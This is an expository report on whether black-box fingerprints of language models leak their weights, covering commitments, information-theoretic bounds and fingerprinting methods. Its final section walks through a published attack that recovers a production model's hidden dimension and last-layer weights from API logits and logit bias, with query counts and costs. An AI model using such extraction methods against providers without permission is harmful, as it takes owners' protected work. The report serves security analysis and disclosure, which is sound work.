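# Does a black-box fingerprint reveal a model's weights? Query answers, Merkle commitments and the proof a privacy claim needs

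## The claim and the concepts it rests on

A behavioural fingerprint of an AI model is a record computed from the model's answers to chosen prompts and used to recognise the same model later. Any customer can take one, because it requires only sending text to the model and reading its replies. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar services, this makes fingerprinting attractive to researchers and auditors who want to know which model is answering them but cannot look inside it.

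The companies that train the leading models mostly keep the models' internals secret. A fingerprint is shared with others, so it might reveal part of what these companies keep secret. One defence is that it cannot, because the fingerprint uses only the model's outputs, its publisher releases only summaries of them, and a cryptographic commitment hides the underlying vectors (lists of numbers). How much these steps protect depends on exactly what each one guarantees.

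### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a very large formula. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers in that formula that training sets. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without going through the company that trained it.

Most users reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. This is called *black-box access* because the user can send inputs and see answers, but can't see the weights or the values the model computes along the way. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from white-box access, where the examiner has the weights, and from a grey-box case in between.

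Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Many layers of arithmetic then turn the tokens into a single internal vector. The length of that vector is the *hidden dimension*, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix and produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation as

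f(p) = softmax(**W** · g(p))

where p is the prompt, g is everything the model does before the last layer, and **W** is the matrix of that layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, **W** has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "a" and 1 for "the". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The logarithms of these, the *log-probabilities*, are −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07. Each equals the original logit minus the same constant, about 5.07. Someone who sees all the log-probabilities therefore knows the exact gaps between the logits but not the constant, which depends on the prompt. The service then draws a token according to the probabilities, most likely "Paris", adds it to the text and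 repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

APIs differ in what they return to the user. Some return only text, while others add log-probabilities for the top few tokens. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logits. "Output" can therefore mean anything from one sampled word to tens of thousands of precise numbers, and a defence that rests on using "only outputs" does not distinguish between these cases.

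### What a fingerprint is for

The model name on an API does not reliably identify the model behind it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update in April 2025. OpenAI rolled the change back within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A researcher who had tested it days earlier could not know whether the findings still applied.

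OpenAI attaches an identifying string called "system_fingerprint" to its replies, but this is a label the provider assigns and has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it across six model names over two months and found that no endpoint, not even a dated snapshot, was stable enough to serve as a reference. They see two alternatives, which are cryptographic attestation run by the provider inside its own infrastructure and behavioural fingerprinting by an outsider through the API.

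Such a fingerprint can be very simple. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models in four languages for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. His fingerprint is the distribution of the answers, meaning how often the model gave 42, 73 or any other number. Each query uses one token of output. He found an endpoint sold under a proprietary brand as a flagship model, and he could not tell its answers apart from those of a Qwen model that anyone can download.

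Fingerprints can help check that a provider serves the model it advertises. Owners also want to trace copies, because somebody who obtains a model can retrain it a little and release it under another name. Auditors and regulators need to tie a safety finding to the system they tested. A match alone is not conclusive in any of these cases. Liu and colleagues describe such conclusions as generally probabilistic, and *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a fingerprinting method based on ordinary text queries, warns that similar responses do not establish that anyone copied weights.

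This report distinguishes four parties. The *owner* trained the model and wants to keep its weights private. The *provider* runs the model and answers requests. OpenAI is both owner and provider of its own models, while a reseller provides models that others own. The *auditor* sends the prompts and computes the fingerprint, and so holds the *transcript*, the full list of prompts sent and answers received. The auditor can be a regulator, a customer, or an owner who suspects that someone else's service runs a copy of its model. The *public* sees what the auditor publishes and what the API offers to anyone with an account.

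Anyone making a privacy claim has to specify which of these parties it is about. An auditor with the transcript has far more information than a reader of the published summary, so the transcript could compromise privacy even if the published fingerprint does not.

### What owners have to lose

The most obvious loss is theft of the whole model. Liu and colleagues cite a reported training cost of over $100 million for GPT-4, and describe the 2024 leak of the Miqu model on the sharing site Hugging Face as unauthorised redistribution. A fingerprint would have to leak an enormous amount of information about the weights to cause a comparable loss.

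Leaks of information other than the weights matter too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withholds the architecture, including the model's size. Carlini and colleagues note that developers usually cite competition and safety as reasons for such secrecy, since a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Either reason can justify hiding a single number. For example, the hidden dimension often correlates with the total number of parameters, so it can be a clue to a trade secret even though it is not a weight.

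A fingerprint can also reveal information that isn't about any particular weight. *DistDNA* points out that a fingerprint can expose a provider's choice of model without the provider's consent, and recommends protecting query sets and stored fingerprints where they would disclose proprietary details of a deployment. For example, a reseller might secretly run a cheap open model under the name of an expensive one. The open model's weights are already public, so even a perfect proof that "the weights stay private" would not keep the reseller's choice secret, though it is not obvious that anyone should want to protect that secret.

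### The defence in three parts

In a complete scheme, an auditor sends a few thousand prompts and turns the answers to each into a vector, such as the frequencies of the different answers or a list of log-probabilities. She condenses the vectors into a short summary, for instance by averaging them, and publishes it. She also publishes a *Merkle root* so that she can later show she did not alter the vectors. To compute the root, she runs each vector through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. If somebody later wants to check one vector, she provides an *opening*, which consists of the vector and the few hashes needed to recompute the root.

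The root serves as a *commitment*, a short published value that fixes a secret message. The holder can reveal the message later, and others can check that it matches the value. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model has passed an audit. Customers want assurance that the company still runs that model, but the company does not want to show it to them. A commitment made during the audit ties the company to one model.

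A commitment is *binding* if nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. It is *hiding* if an observer can learn nothing about the message from it before the opening. Neither property implies the other. For example, a company that published its entire model would be bound to that model but would have hidden nothing.

Some proposals for checking AI services already use commitments. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes providers that commit to facts about a model, such as its training data, and open the commitment to a regulator. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the commitments cover the model's weights and the internal values of a computation. The protocol in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) is closer to the auditor's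 scheme, but the provider, not the auditor, makes the commitment. The provider publishes a 32-byte Merkle root over one record per position in the text, and a verifier asks to see randomly chosen records.

With these pieces in place, the strongest version of the defence comes to three claims:

- *The output claim.* The auditor computes the fingerprint from the model's answers alone, so it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what queries reveal.
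- *The summary claim.* Publishing summaries in place of the raw answers reveals less than publishing the answers would.
- *The commitment claim.* A Merkle commitment to the vectors reveals nothing about them.

From these the defender concludes that the weights stay private.

The claim is best treated as a line of reasoning to test, not as a particular author's thesis, though some published work comes near it. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) propose a public fingerprint that they describe as privacy-preserving. Despite the title, they build it by comparing the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, which requires full access to the model. Privacy is meant to come from hashing and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker of a statement without disclosing anything else. Xu and Sheng call their routes to black-box verification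 theoretical constructs. *HuRef* (2023) also combines a public fingerprint, in the form of an image, with zero-knowledge proofs, and computes the fingerprint from the model's parameters.

Neither of these methods can rely on the output claim, which applies only to strictly behavioural fingerprints like Bruckner's. A fingerprint computed from weights or internal values may contain information that no query would reveal, so its designers have to protect it by other means.

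*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) makes a claim close to the commitment claim, but with a condition. It describes a system in which each party can check its own record against a Merkle root, and states that the neighbouring hashes each party receives reveal nothing about other parties' records "with salted leaves". A *salt* is a secret random string hashed together with the item. The defence states the commitment claim without this condition.

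The output claim is that no more is revealed than queries could reveal, and the summary claim is that less is revealed than the raw answers would reveal. Only the commitment claim is absolute, and it concerns the vectors, not the weights. Even a root that hides the vectors perfectly does not limit what can be learned from the summary that the auditor publishes alongside it. If the root exposed every vector but the output claim were true, the exposure would still reveal no more than queries could have. The defence therefore depends mostly on the output claim and on how much queries reveal.

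### "Nothing beyond queries" and "nothing"

The usual baseline is an idealised API. Carlini and colleagues assume that the API is a *perfect oracle*, which returns an answer y to a prompt p and leaks nothing about the model except what follows from p and y. An attacker cannot, for example, infer anything about the underlying system from how long replies take. Real services may well leak in such ways, but the assumption excludes these leaks so that the answers can be studied alone.

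The perfect oracle limits the attacker to prompts and answers, but it doesn't limit what the answers contain. For example, a model might have a single weight w and multiply any number it receives by w. Even if its API is a perfect oracle, an attacker who sends the number 1 gets back w, which is the entire model. Another model might return the same reply whatever its weights are, so that no number of queries reveals anything about them. A fingerprint could reveal "nothing beyond what queries reveal" in both cases, so this claim is compatible with an attacker learning all of a model's weights, part of them, or nothing.

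Real language models fall somewhere in between, and queries alone can reveal some of their weights. Under the perfect-oracle assumption and with typical API access, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, up to certain symmetries, for under $20. An owner of either model would have been wrong to take "nothing beyond queries" to mean that nothing about the weights was revealed.

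Another reason for caution is that the same data can both identify a model and leak information about its weights. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) builds its fingerprint from logits because they carry so much model-specific information, and cites the last-layer attack as its starting point. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) observes that researchers have used the geometric constraints on a model's outputs both to extract hidden details and to identify the source of an output. This doesn't show that every fingerprint leaks weights, and Bruckner's counts of one-word answers contain much less information than a table of logits. But if a method identifies models well because its data closely reflect the weights, we can't assume that the data reveal nothing about them.

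The baseline of "what anyone could learn by querying" depends on the *reference interface*, the API access that the public is assumed to have already, and that access can change. After the last-layer attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. A transcript from before the change may hold answers that a customer today cannot get, or can get only at a much higher price. Similarly, a provider may give an auditor full logits while ordinary customers see only text. In both cases the fingerprint still comes from outputs alone, but the public may be unable to get those outputs by querying.

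## Why a fingerprint cannot reveal more than the answers it is computed from

The output claim is that a fingerprint reveals nothing beyond what queries reveal. A standard theorem of information theory supports this claim, because it shows that a fingerprint can't reveal more than the transcript it is computed from. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either of them reveals little, and it doesn't support the claim when the auditor has access that the public lacks.

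### The data-processing inequality

Let W stand for all of a model's weights (not only the last layer), T for the transcript and F for the fingerprint. An outsider doesn't know W, but she can assign a probability to each possibility. The *entropy* H(W) measures her uncertainty in bits. If she thinks four models are equally likely, H(W) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. H(W|T) is the uncertainty she has left, on average, after seeing the transcript. Tulsiani (2025), in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, defines the *mutual information* between two such quantities as the difference:

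I(W;T) = H(W) − H(W|T)

This is zero if the transcript has no connection with the weights, and equals H(W) if the transcript settles what the weights are.

Suppose the four models are A, B, C and D, and the auditor asks the model behind an API to name a colour. A always answers "red", B answers "blue", and C and D both answer "green". "Red" or "blue" identifies the model, while "green" leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty. Since "green" comes up half the time, 0.5 bits remain on average, and the transcript carries 1.5 bits. Now suppose the auditor publishes only whether the answer was "green". Her readers are left with two candidates either way, so this fingerprint carries 1 bit. No fingerprint computed from the answer can distinguish C from D, because they give the same answer.

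The *data-processing inequality* generalises this. If the auditor computes F from T alone, then

I(W;F) ≤ I(W;T)

A reader who has the transcript can compute the fingerprint herself, so giving it to her adds no information, and H(W|T) = H(W|T,F). Taking away the transcript and leaving her the fingerprint cannot reduce her average uncertainty about the weights, so H(W|T,F) ≤ H(W|F). Therefore H(W|T) ≤ H(W|F). Subtracting each side from H(W) reverses the inequality and gives the result.

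The proof needs only that W, T and F form what Tulsiani calls a *Markov chain*, meaning that once we know T, F gives no further information about W. This holds however the auditor processes the answers, whether she averages them or feeds them to another neural network. She can also add random noise, as long as it has no connection with the weights except through the answers. She can choose each prompt based on earlier answers, and the model may sample its answers at random.

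A fingerprint can reveal more to readers who know other things about the model, as they usually do. Tulsiani gives an example with two independent random bits and a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first two reveal nothing about each other, but someone who knows the third can work out one from the other. Similarly, a fingerprint that reveals nothing by itself might reveal something when combined with an older fingerprint of the same model. The inequality still holds for such a reader, because the transcript and the same background knowledge would reveal at least as much.

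### Why the leakage cannot be zero

A fingerprint must carry some information about a model's weights to identify the model, because an auditor could only guess from a fingerprint that was independent of them. Suppose she has N equally likely models that differ only in their weights, and the fingerprint always identifies the right one. Her uncertainty falls from log₂ N bits to zero, so the fingerprint must carry at least log₂ N bits of information about the weights. For 1,024 models, this is 10 bits.

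Real fingerprints sometimes identify the wrong model, so they need to carry slightly less information. The lecture notes *Properties of measures of information* prove a version of *Fano's inequality*. If N cases are equally likely, the probability of error is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N, where I is the mutual information in bits. With 1,024 models and an error rate of 5%, the fingerprint must carry at least 8.5 bits. A tighter version in Tulsiani's notes raises this to about 9.2 bits.

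The number of bits a fingerprint reveals is a poor measure of the harm it does. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests fingerprints on variants of seven open base models, including members of the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Fewer than three bits are enough to identify which of the seven a reseller is using, and anyone can then download that model's billions of weights. If the candidates are instead seven unreleased versions of an owner's model, the same number of bits identifies the version that is running but reveals none of its weights.

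The calculation also assumes that the true model is among the N candidates. *DistDNA* warns that false attribution is a particular risk when the right model is missing from the auditor's collection, and recommends further evidence before acting on a match. An operator checking its own service for accidental changes can meet this assumption more easily, because it can record fingerprints of every version it might be running.

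### How much fits in a fingerprint

A fingerprint's size also limits what it can reveal, because a message of b bits can carry at most b bits of information. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits. That is 3.5 million times as much as a fingerprint of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each, which takes up 32,000 bits. No method could reconstruct an unknown model of this size from such a fingerprint.

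The size bound is reassuring about theft of the whole model, but a fingerprint could still hold smaller secrets. Thirteen bits can express any whole number up to 8,191, which covers the hidden dimension of 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The same 32,000 bits could hold 2,000 of the weights exactly. The bound leaves such leaks possible but doesn't show that they happen.

The bound on the published fingerprint also does not protect the owner from the auditor, whose transcript can be far larger. One answer with full logits from that LLaMA model contains 32,000 numbers, or about a million bits at 32 bits each. An answer in Bruckner's test is a number between 1 and 100, which carries at most about 6.6 bits, so even the auditor can learn at most about 6,600 bits from a thousand such answers.

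### When the auditor has more than the public

The inequality compares the fingerprint with the auditor's transcript, while the output claim compares it with what anyone could learn by querying the model. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the public could have obtained an equally informative transcript.

If the auditor gets log-probabilities and the public gets only text, the public can still estimate the probabilities, but slowly, by asking the same question repeatedly. In the earlier "Paris" example, the token "a" had a probability of 0.047. Estimating this with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 45,000 samples, while an API that returns log-probabilities gives it in one reply. A token with a probability of one in a billion would hardly ever appear in the samples. Log-probabilities also identify the model efficiently. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*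 describes a geometric signature that can be detected in any single set of log-probabilities, without the prompt.

An API could also return a ranking of the tokens, from most to least likely, without their probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, show that this is enough to identify a model, because the last layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. They found that a toy last layer with seven tokens and a hidden dimension of three could produce 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. They also took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small model, and found that after one more training step the model could no longer produce any of them.

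Full rankings also reveal the last layer approximately. Finlayson and colleagues found that an API can prevent this by returning only the top k tokens, if k is small enough, and that this shorter ranking can still identify the model. So identifying a model doesn't always require data that expose its weights. But it can require a very long ranking. In a test on one ranking from the model Olmo 3 8B, they needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell it apart from its instruction-trained version.

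The auditor may also have the same kind of access as the public but a bigger budget. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) studied how the number and choice of prompts affect what an outsider can learn. They trained 100 variants of a small Qwen model, half of them on data that included questions about politics and government, and tried to use the models' answers to tell the two halves apart. Five prompts about politics separated them well, while five on unrelated topics did much worse, though still better than chance on average.

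They also proved that the probability of learning nothing useful falls exponentially with the number of prompts. Their bound has a second term, which shrinks as the outsider gets more labelled models to compare with. In the simplest case, if half of the available prompts are uninformative, the chance that ten random prompts are all uninformative is less than 0.1%. If nine in ten are uninformative, that chance is 59% for five random prompts and 0.5% for fifty. So an auditor who can send many more prompts than the public may learn things that the public probably would not.

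Limited computing power creates a similar gap, because mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common encryption method, under a known public key. The encrypted text in principle determines the message, so both contain the same information, but a reader without the private key can use only the decrypted text.

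Xu and colleagues therefore define a different measure of how much the data improve the best predictions a reader can make with a limited set of methods. This measure equals mutual information when the set contains every possible method. With a smaller set, processing can increase the information, and the data-processing inequality fails. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that seems to have learned almost nothing by the classical measures, even though it reached superhuman play from simple rules and no human games.

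An auditor could spend months of computing time reconstructing part of a network from its answers, then publish the result as a "fingerprint". The transcript of those answers would contain at least as much information, but most people who had the transcript could not extract that information. Fingerprints made of averages and counts don't have this problem, because anyone with the transcript can compute them in seconds.

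### Prompts chosen with access to the weights

The prompts can carry information too. In *RESF* (2025), Hu, Bai and colleagues describe a fingerprint that lets a model's owner detect whether a cloud provider has tampered with the model. The owner uses the weights to choose the prompts, although checking the fingerprint requires only text answers from the API, as in a black-box method.

A good prompt for this purpose gets a stable answer from the original model and a different one after even a small change to the weights. Hu and colleagues look for prompts x that maximise

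J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

H(x) is the entropy of the model's next token, which is low if the model nearly always gives the same one. S(x) is the size of the gradient of that entropy with respect to the weights, which measures how much the entropy changes when the weights change slightly. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from random tokens and adjusts them for 500 steps as if they were continuous vectors, then spends another 200 steps turning the result into real tokens. A typical prompt has 20 tokens. Producing 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about eight hours on two GPUs.

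Access to the weights makes changes to a model much easier to detect. Hu and colleagues retrained all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that included poisoned examples. Using the same detection procedure, one optimised prompt detected the change in 89.4% of tests, compared with 23.7% for an unoptimised prompt.

These prompts are computed directly from the weights, so publishing them can leak information about the weights. The data-processing inequality still holds if we count the prompts as part of the transcript, but a customer could not have produced that transcript, because a customer can't compute S(x). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt can carry up to about 300 bits, and 100 prompts up to about 30,000. The real leakage is probably much smaller, because many different prompts would work equally well. This is a guess, since Hu and colleagues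 measured how well the prompts detect tampering, not what they reveal about the weights.

The owner also stores the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the fingerprint. The public cannot see these probabilities, because the API that the auditor later checks returns only text. An auditor can avoid the problem with the prompts by taking them from a fixed public list or drawing them at random. An owner who prefers optimised prompts has to count them as part of what the fingerprint discloses.

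The argument does not cover fingerprints that include internal activations, the values a model computes on the way to its answer. These fingerprints can reveal far more than answers do. The proof system in *Sable* (2026) opens such values, so a provider that used it for a closed model would end up publishing the model.

| What the auditor uses | What it adds | Does the output claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
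| Sampled text | The tokens that came up, and rough probabilities after many repetitions | Yes, if the public can afford as many queries |
| Short token rankings | The order of the most likely tokens, which can identify a model if the list is long enough | Only if the public gets the same rankings |
| Full token rankings | Enough to approximate the last layer | Only if the public gets full rankings |
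| Log-probabilities or logits | Precise gaps between the scores of tokens, including rare ones | Only if the public gets them too |
| Prompts optimised with the weights | Information in the choice of prompts, and more sensitive answers | No, unless the prompts are already public |
| Internal activations | Values that do not appear in any answer | No |

### Can a gradient reveal more than an output?

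Shao and colleagues propose ZeroPrint, a fingerprint that uses only text answers. They argue that the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input contains more information about the weights than the output does. This seems to contradict the inequality, because an auditor who can estimate the gradient from outputs would appear to have created information by processing them.

Shao and colleagues' theorem concerns a single unit of a neural network, y = f(wx + k), where x is the input, w a weight, k a constant and f a nonlinear function. The gradient with respect to x is w · f′(wx + k), which contains w as a direct factor, whereas f may leave little of w's effect visible in the output. They compare the output and the gradient using *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the distribution of an observation changes when a parameter changes.

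They assume that x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Then wx + k is also normal, and its Fisher information about w is 2/w². The output y is a function of wx + k, so it can't have more than this. (This step of the proof is itself an application of the data-processing inequality.) For the gradient they replace f′ by a straight line and get

c₁²/(w⁴c₂²σ²) + 8/w²

where c₁ and c₂ are the first and second derivatives of f at k, and c₂ must not be zero. If w, c₁, c₂ and σ are all 1, the output has a Fisher information of at most 2 and the gradient about 9.

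None of this conflicts with the inequality, because an auditor can't compute the exact gradient from a single output and has to estimate it from several. Suppose a model returns wx + k and the auditor knows neither w nor k. (The theorem doesn't cover linear models like this one, but the arithmetic is easier to follow.) She sends 2 and gets 7, which fits many pairs of w and k. She then sends 3 and gets 10, so she knows that the slope w is 3. She learns more about w from the slope than from either answer alone. But the two answers together also give her k, which is 1, and she can't get k from the slope, so the gradient contains less information than the answers she computed it from.

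The theorem also treats the input as random and unseen, whereas an auditor writes the prompts herself. If she knew k and a nonzero x, and could invert f, a single exact output would give her w. A language model consists of a vast number of such units, so a result about one of them can at best motivate the method.

ZeroPrint takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing three words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. A separate model turns each prompt and each answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and ZeroPrint averages the vectors of the 20 answers to each prompt. For each original prompt, it then fits a matrix that predicts how the answer vector changes when the prompt vector changes, and it averages the two matrices to get the fingerprint.

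This 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, but everything in it that depends on the tested model is computed from ten averaged answer vectors, which contain 7,680 numbers in total. Those vectors are in turn computed from the 200 answers.

Shao and colleagues report that ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 on a benchmark of 149 model instances. The AUC is the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The four black-box methods they compared it with scored between 0.581 and 0.712, and the difference between the best of them and ZeroPrint is within the margin of error. A method with access to the models' internal values scored 0.896. ZeroPrint's AUC rose with the number of answers it used, from 0.607 with 10 queries to 0.778 with 600.

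## What logits reveal about a model's last layer

ZeroPrint works from text alone. Complete logits give an auditor far more information, and their pattern exposes the layer that produced them.

### Why the answers fill only a small space

The last layer multiplies **W** by the hidden vector g(p), which has length h, to get l logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so the layer computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers. Most lists of 32,000 numbers therefore cannot be this layer's output, whatever the prompt.

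A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows the effect. Let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To get the logit of a token, the model multiplies its row by the hidden vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. For the hidden vector (1, 2), the third logit is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Three prompts might give these answers:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
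|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| Third | (2, 5) | (2, 5, 7, −3) |

A user sees only the last column. She may notice that the third answer equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. In the last position, for example, 2.6 × (−1) − 0.2 × 2 = −3. She could always find two multipliers that match two positions, but if the answers were unrelated, a match in all four would be very unlikely. Every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, because all the answers lie in a single plane in four-dimensional space.

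Carlini and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. If the columns of a matrix **Q** are the answers to n prompts, and the columns of a matrix **X** are the corresponding hidden vectors, then **Q** = **W** · **X**. The *rank* of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. By the lemma, the rank of **Q** is at most h, and it equals h if both **W** and **X** have rank h.

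Each column of **Q** is **W** times a hidden vector, so it is a combination of the h columns of **W**. At most h such combinations can be linearly independent, so the rank of **Q** is at most h. If **X** has rank h, combinations of its columns produce every possible hidden vector, and the same combinations of the columns of **Q** produce every possible output of **W**. If **W** also has rank h, these outputs fill an h-dimensional space, so **Q** has rank h.

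An API that returns log-probabilities for every token is no safer. Within each answer, the log-probabilities differ from the logits by a constant, which the user can remove by subtracting the answer's average from every entry. The pattern survives because the averages follow it too. In the toy example, the three averages are 1.25, 2.5 and 2.75, and 2.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.75.

Real models round their numbers, so one answer is never exactly a combination of others. Carlini and colleagues handle this with *singular value decomposition*, which writes **Q** as **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ. The columns of **U** and **V** are perpendicular directions of length one, and **Σ** contains the singular values, which measure how far the answers extend in each direction. Directions that come only from rounding have tiny singular values, so the number of singular values before the sudden drop gives the hidden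 dimension. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop appears only with more than 2,048 answers, when the number of significant singular values stops growing.

They tested this on six open models with hidden dimensions from 768 to 8,192, and in five cases the result was off by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768. The model does use only 757 directions at its default precision. The other 11 appear at higher precision, but with much smaller singular values.

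### From the subspace to the weights

The same answers also give the user a version of **W**. In the toy model, she can place the first two answers side by side to get a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). This matrix equals **W** · **G**, where **G** has the first two hidden vectors as its columns and so has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). She has never seen those vectors, so she can't undo the multiplication to recover **W**.

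Her matrix reproduces the answers as well as the real one does. For example, the true last layer produces the third answer from the hidden vector (2, 5), while hers produces it from (2.6, −0.2). She can't determine from logits alone, however many she collects, which of the two matrices the model contains.

With thousands of slightly rounded answers, the decomposition does the same job more accurately. If we multiply both sides of **W** · **X** = **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ by **V** and keep only the h significant directions, we get

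**U** · **Σ** = **W** · (**X** · **V**)

The left side is known, and **X** · **V** is an unknown h × h matrix, so it corresponds to **G**.

Even a cleverer method couldn't find **W** exactly. Suppose the owner multiplies **W** by the inverse of some matrix **S** and changes the earlier layers so that they produce **S** · g(p) instead of g(p). The two changes cancel out, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one to every prompt. Carlini and colleagues prove that such changes are possible in all common designs of the transformer, the architecture that current language models use. For most of these designs, **S** must be a rotation or a reflection, because the layers normalise the length of their inputs.

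For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, **G** contains about 16.8 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million in **W**. The answers therefore reveal roughly 87% of the information in the last layer. An owner could still truthfully say that the exact entries of **W** are private, but this would mean little because the user has a functionally equivalent matrix.

The matrix is of limited use because the user still lacks the rest of the model, which produces the hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier ones, though queries alone can recover some much smaller networks completely. They suggest that the remaining uncertainty might shrink for models whose weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits. Infinitely many matrices have the form **W** · **G**, but only one would have only permitted values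 as entries. Finding it is computationally hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### Getting logits from an API that hides them

APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few tokens, so Carlini and colleagues first had to reconstruct the rest. They used *logit bias*, a setting that lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to steer a model's wording, for example by blocking certain words, but it can also push a rare token onto the short list that the API reports.

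In the earlier example, "Paris", "a" and "the" had logits of 5, 2 and 1. Suppose the API reports only the top two tokens. If the customer adds 10 to the logit of "the", it rises to 11 and the token appears in the results, with a log-probability 6 higher than that of "Paris". She subtracts the 10 she added and learns that the original logit of "the" was 4 lower than that of "Paris". She can repeat this with the other tokens to find the gaps between all the logits.

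This also works, though more slowly, if the API returns no log-probabilities. The customer can raise the bias on "the" until the model answers "the" instead of "Paris", and the bias at which the answer changes is the gap of 4 between their logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind took about 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision. With log-probabilities for the top five tokens, one query gave them four logits at 23 bits each. Since a one-token answer carries at most log₂ l bits, they estimated that no method without log-probabilities could be more than about twice as efficient as theirs.

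### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried their methods on five of its models available on 1 January 2024. The error in the table is the typical difference between an entry of the true matrix **W** and the same entry of the reconstructed one, using the best choice of **G**. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02 on the open models.

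| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Error in **W** | Cost of finding **W** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

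OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. Carlini and colleagues published the dimensions of three models, because OpenAI had already deprecated them, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. They extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights, and then deleted the data.

The attack cost little but needed up to 20 million queries for ada's last layer, nearly all of them to reconstruct the logits. An auditor who received complete logits could do the same with slightly more than 1,024 answers, and an ordinary fingerprint might use that many.

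The logits also revealed how the models normalise the hidden vector before the last layer. Language models usually use LayerNorm or RMSNorm for this. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average from each entry, which removes one dimension. The model normally adds a constant vector afterwards, which hides the loss. But if an outsider subtracts one answer from all the others, the constant cancels out and the rank falls by one. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in the data from ada and babbage, as they expected for models that use LayerNorm.

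After the attack was disclosed, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports. This blocks the method that combines logit bias with log-probabilities, which was about ten times cheaper than the alternatives. The slower method, which needs only logit bias and the model's answers, still works after such a change.

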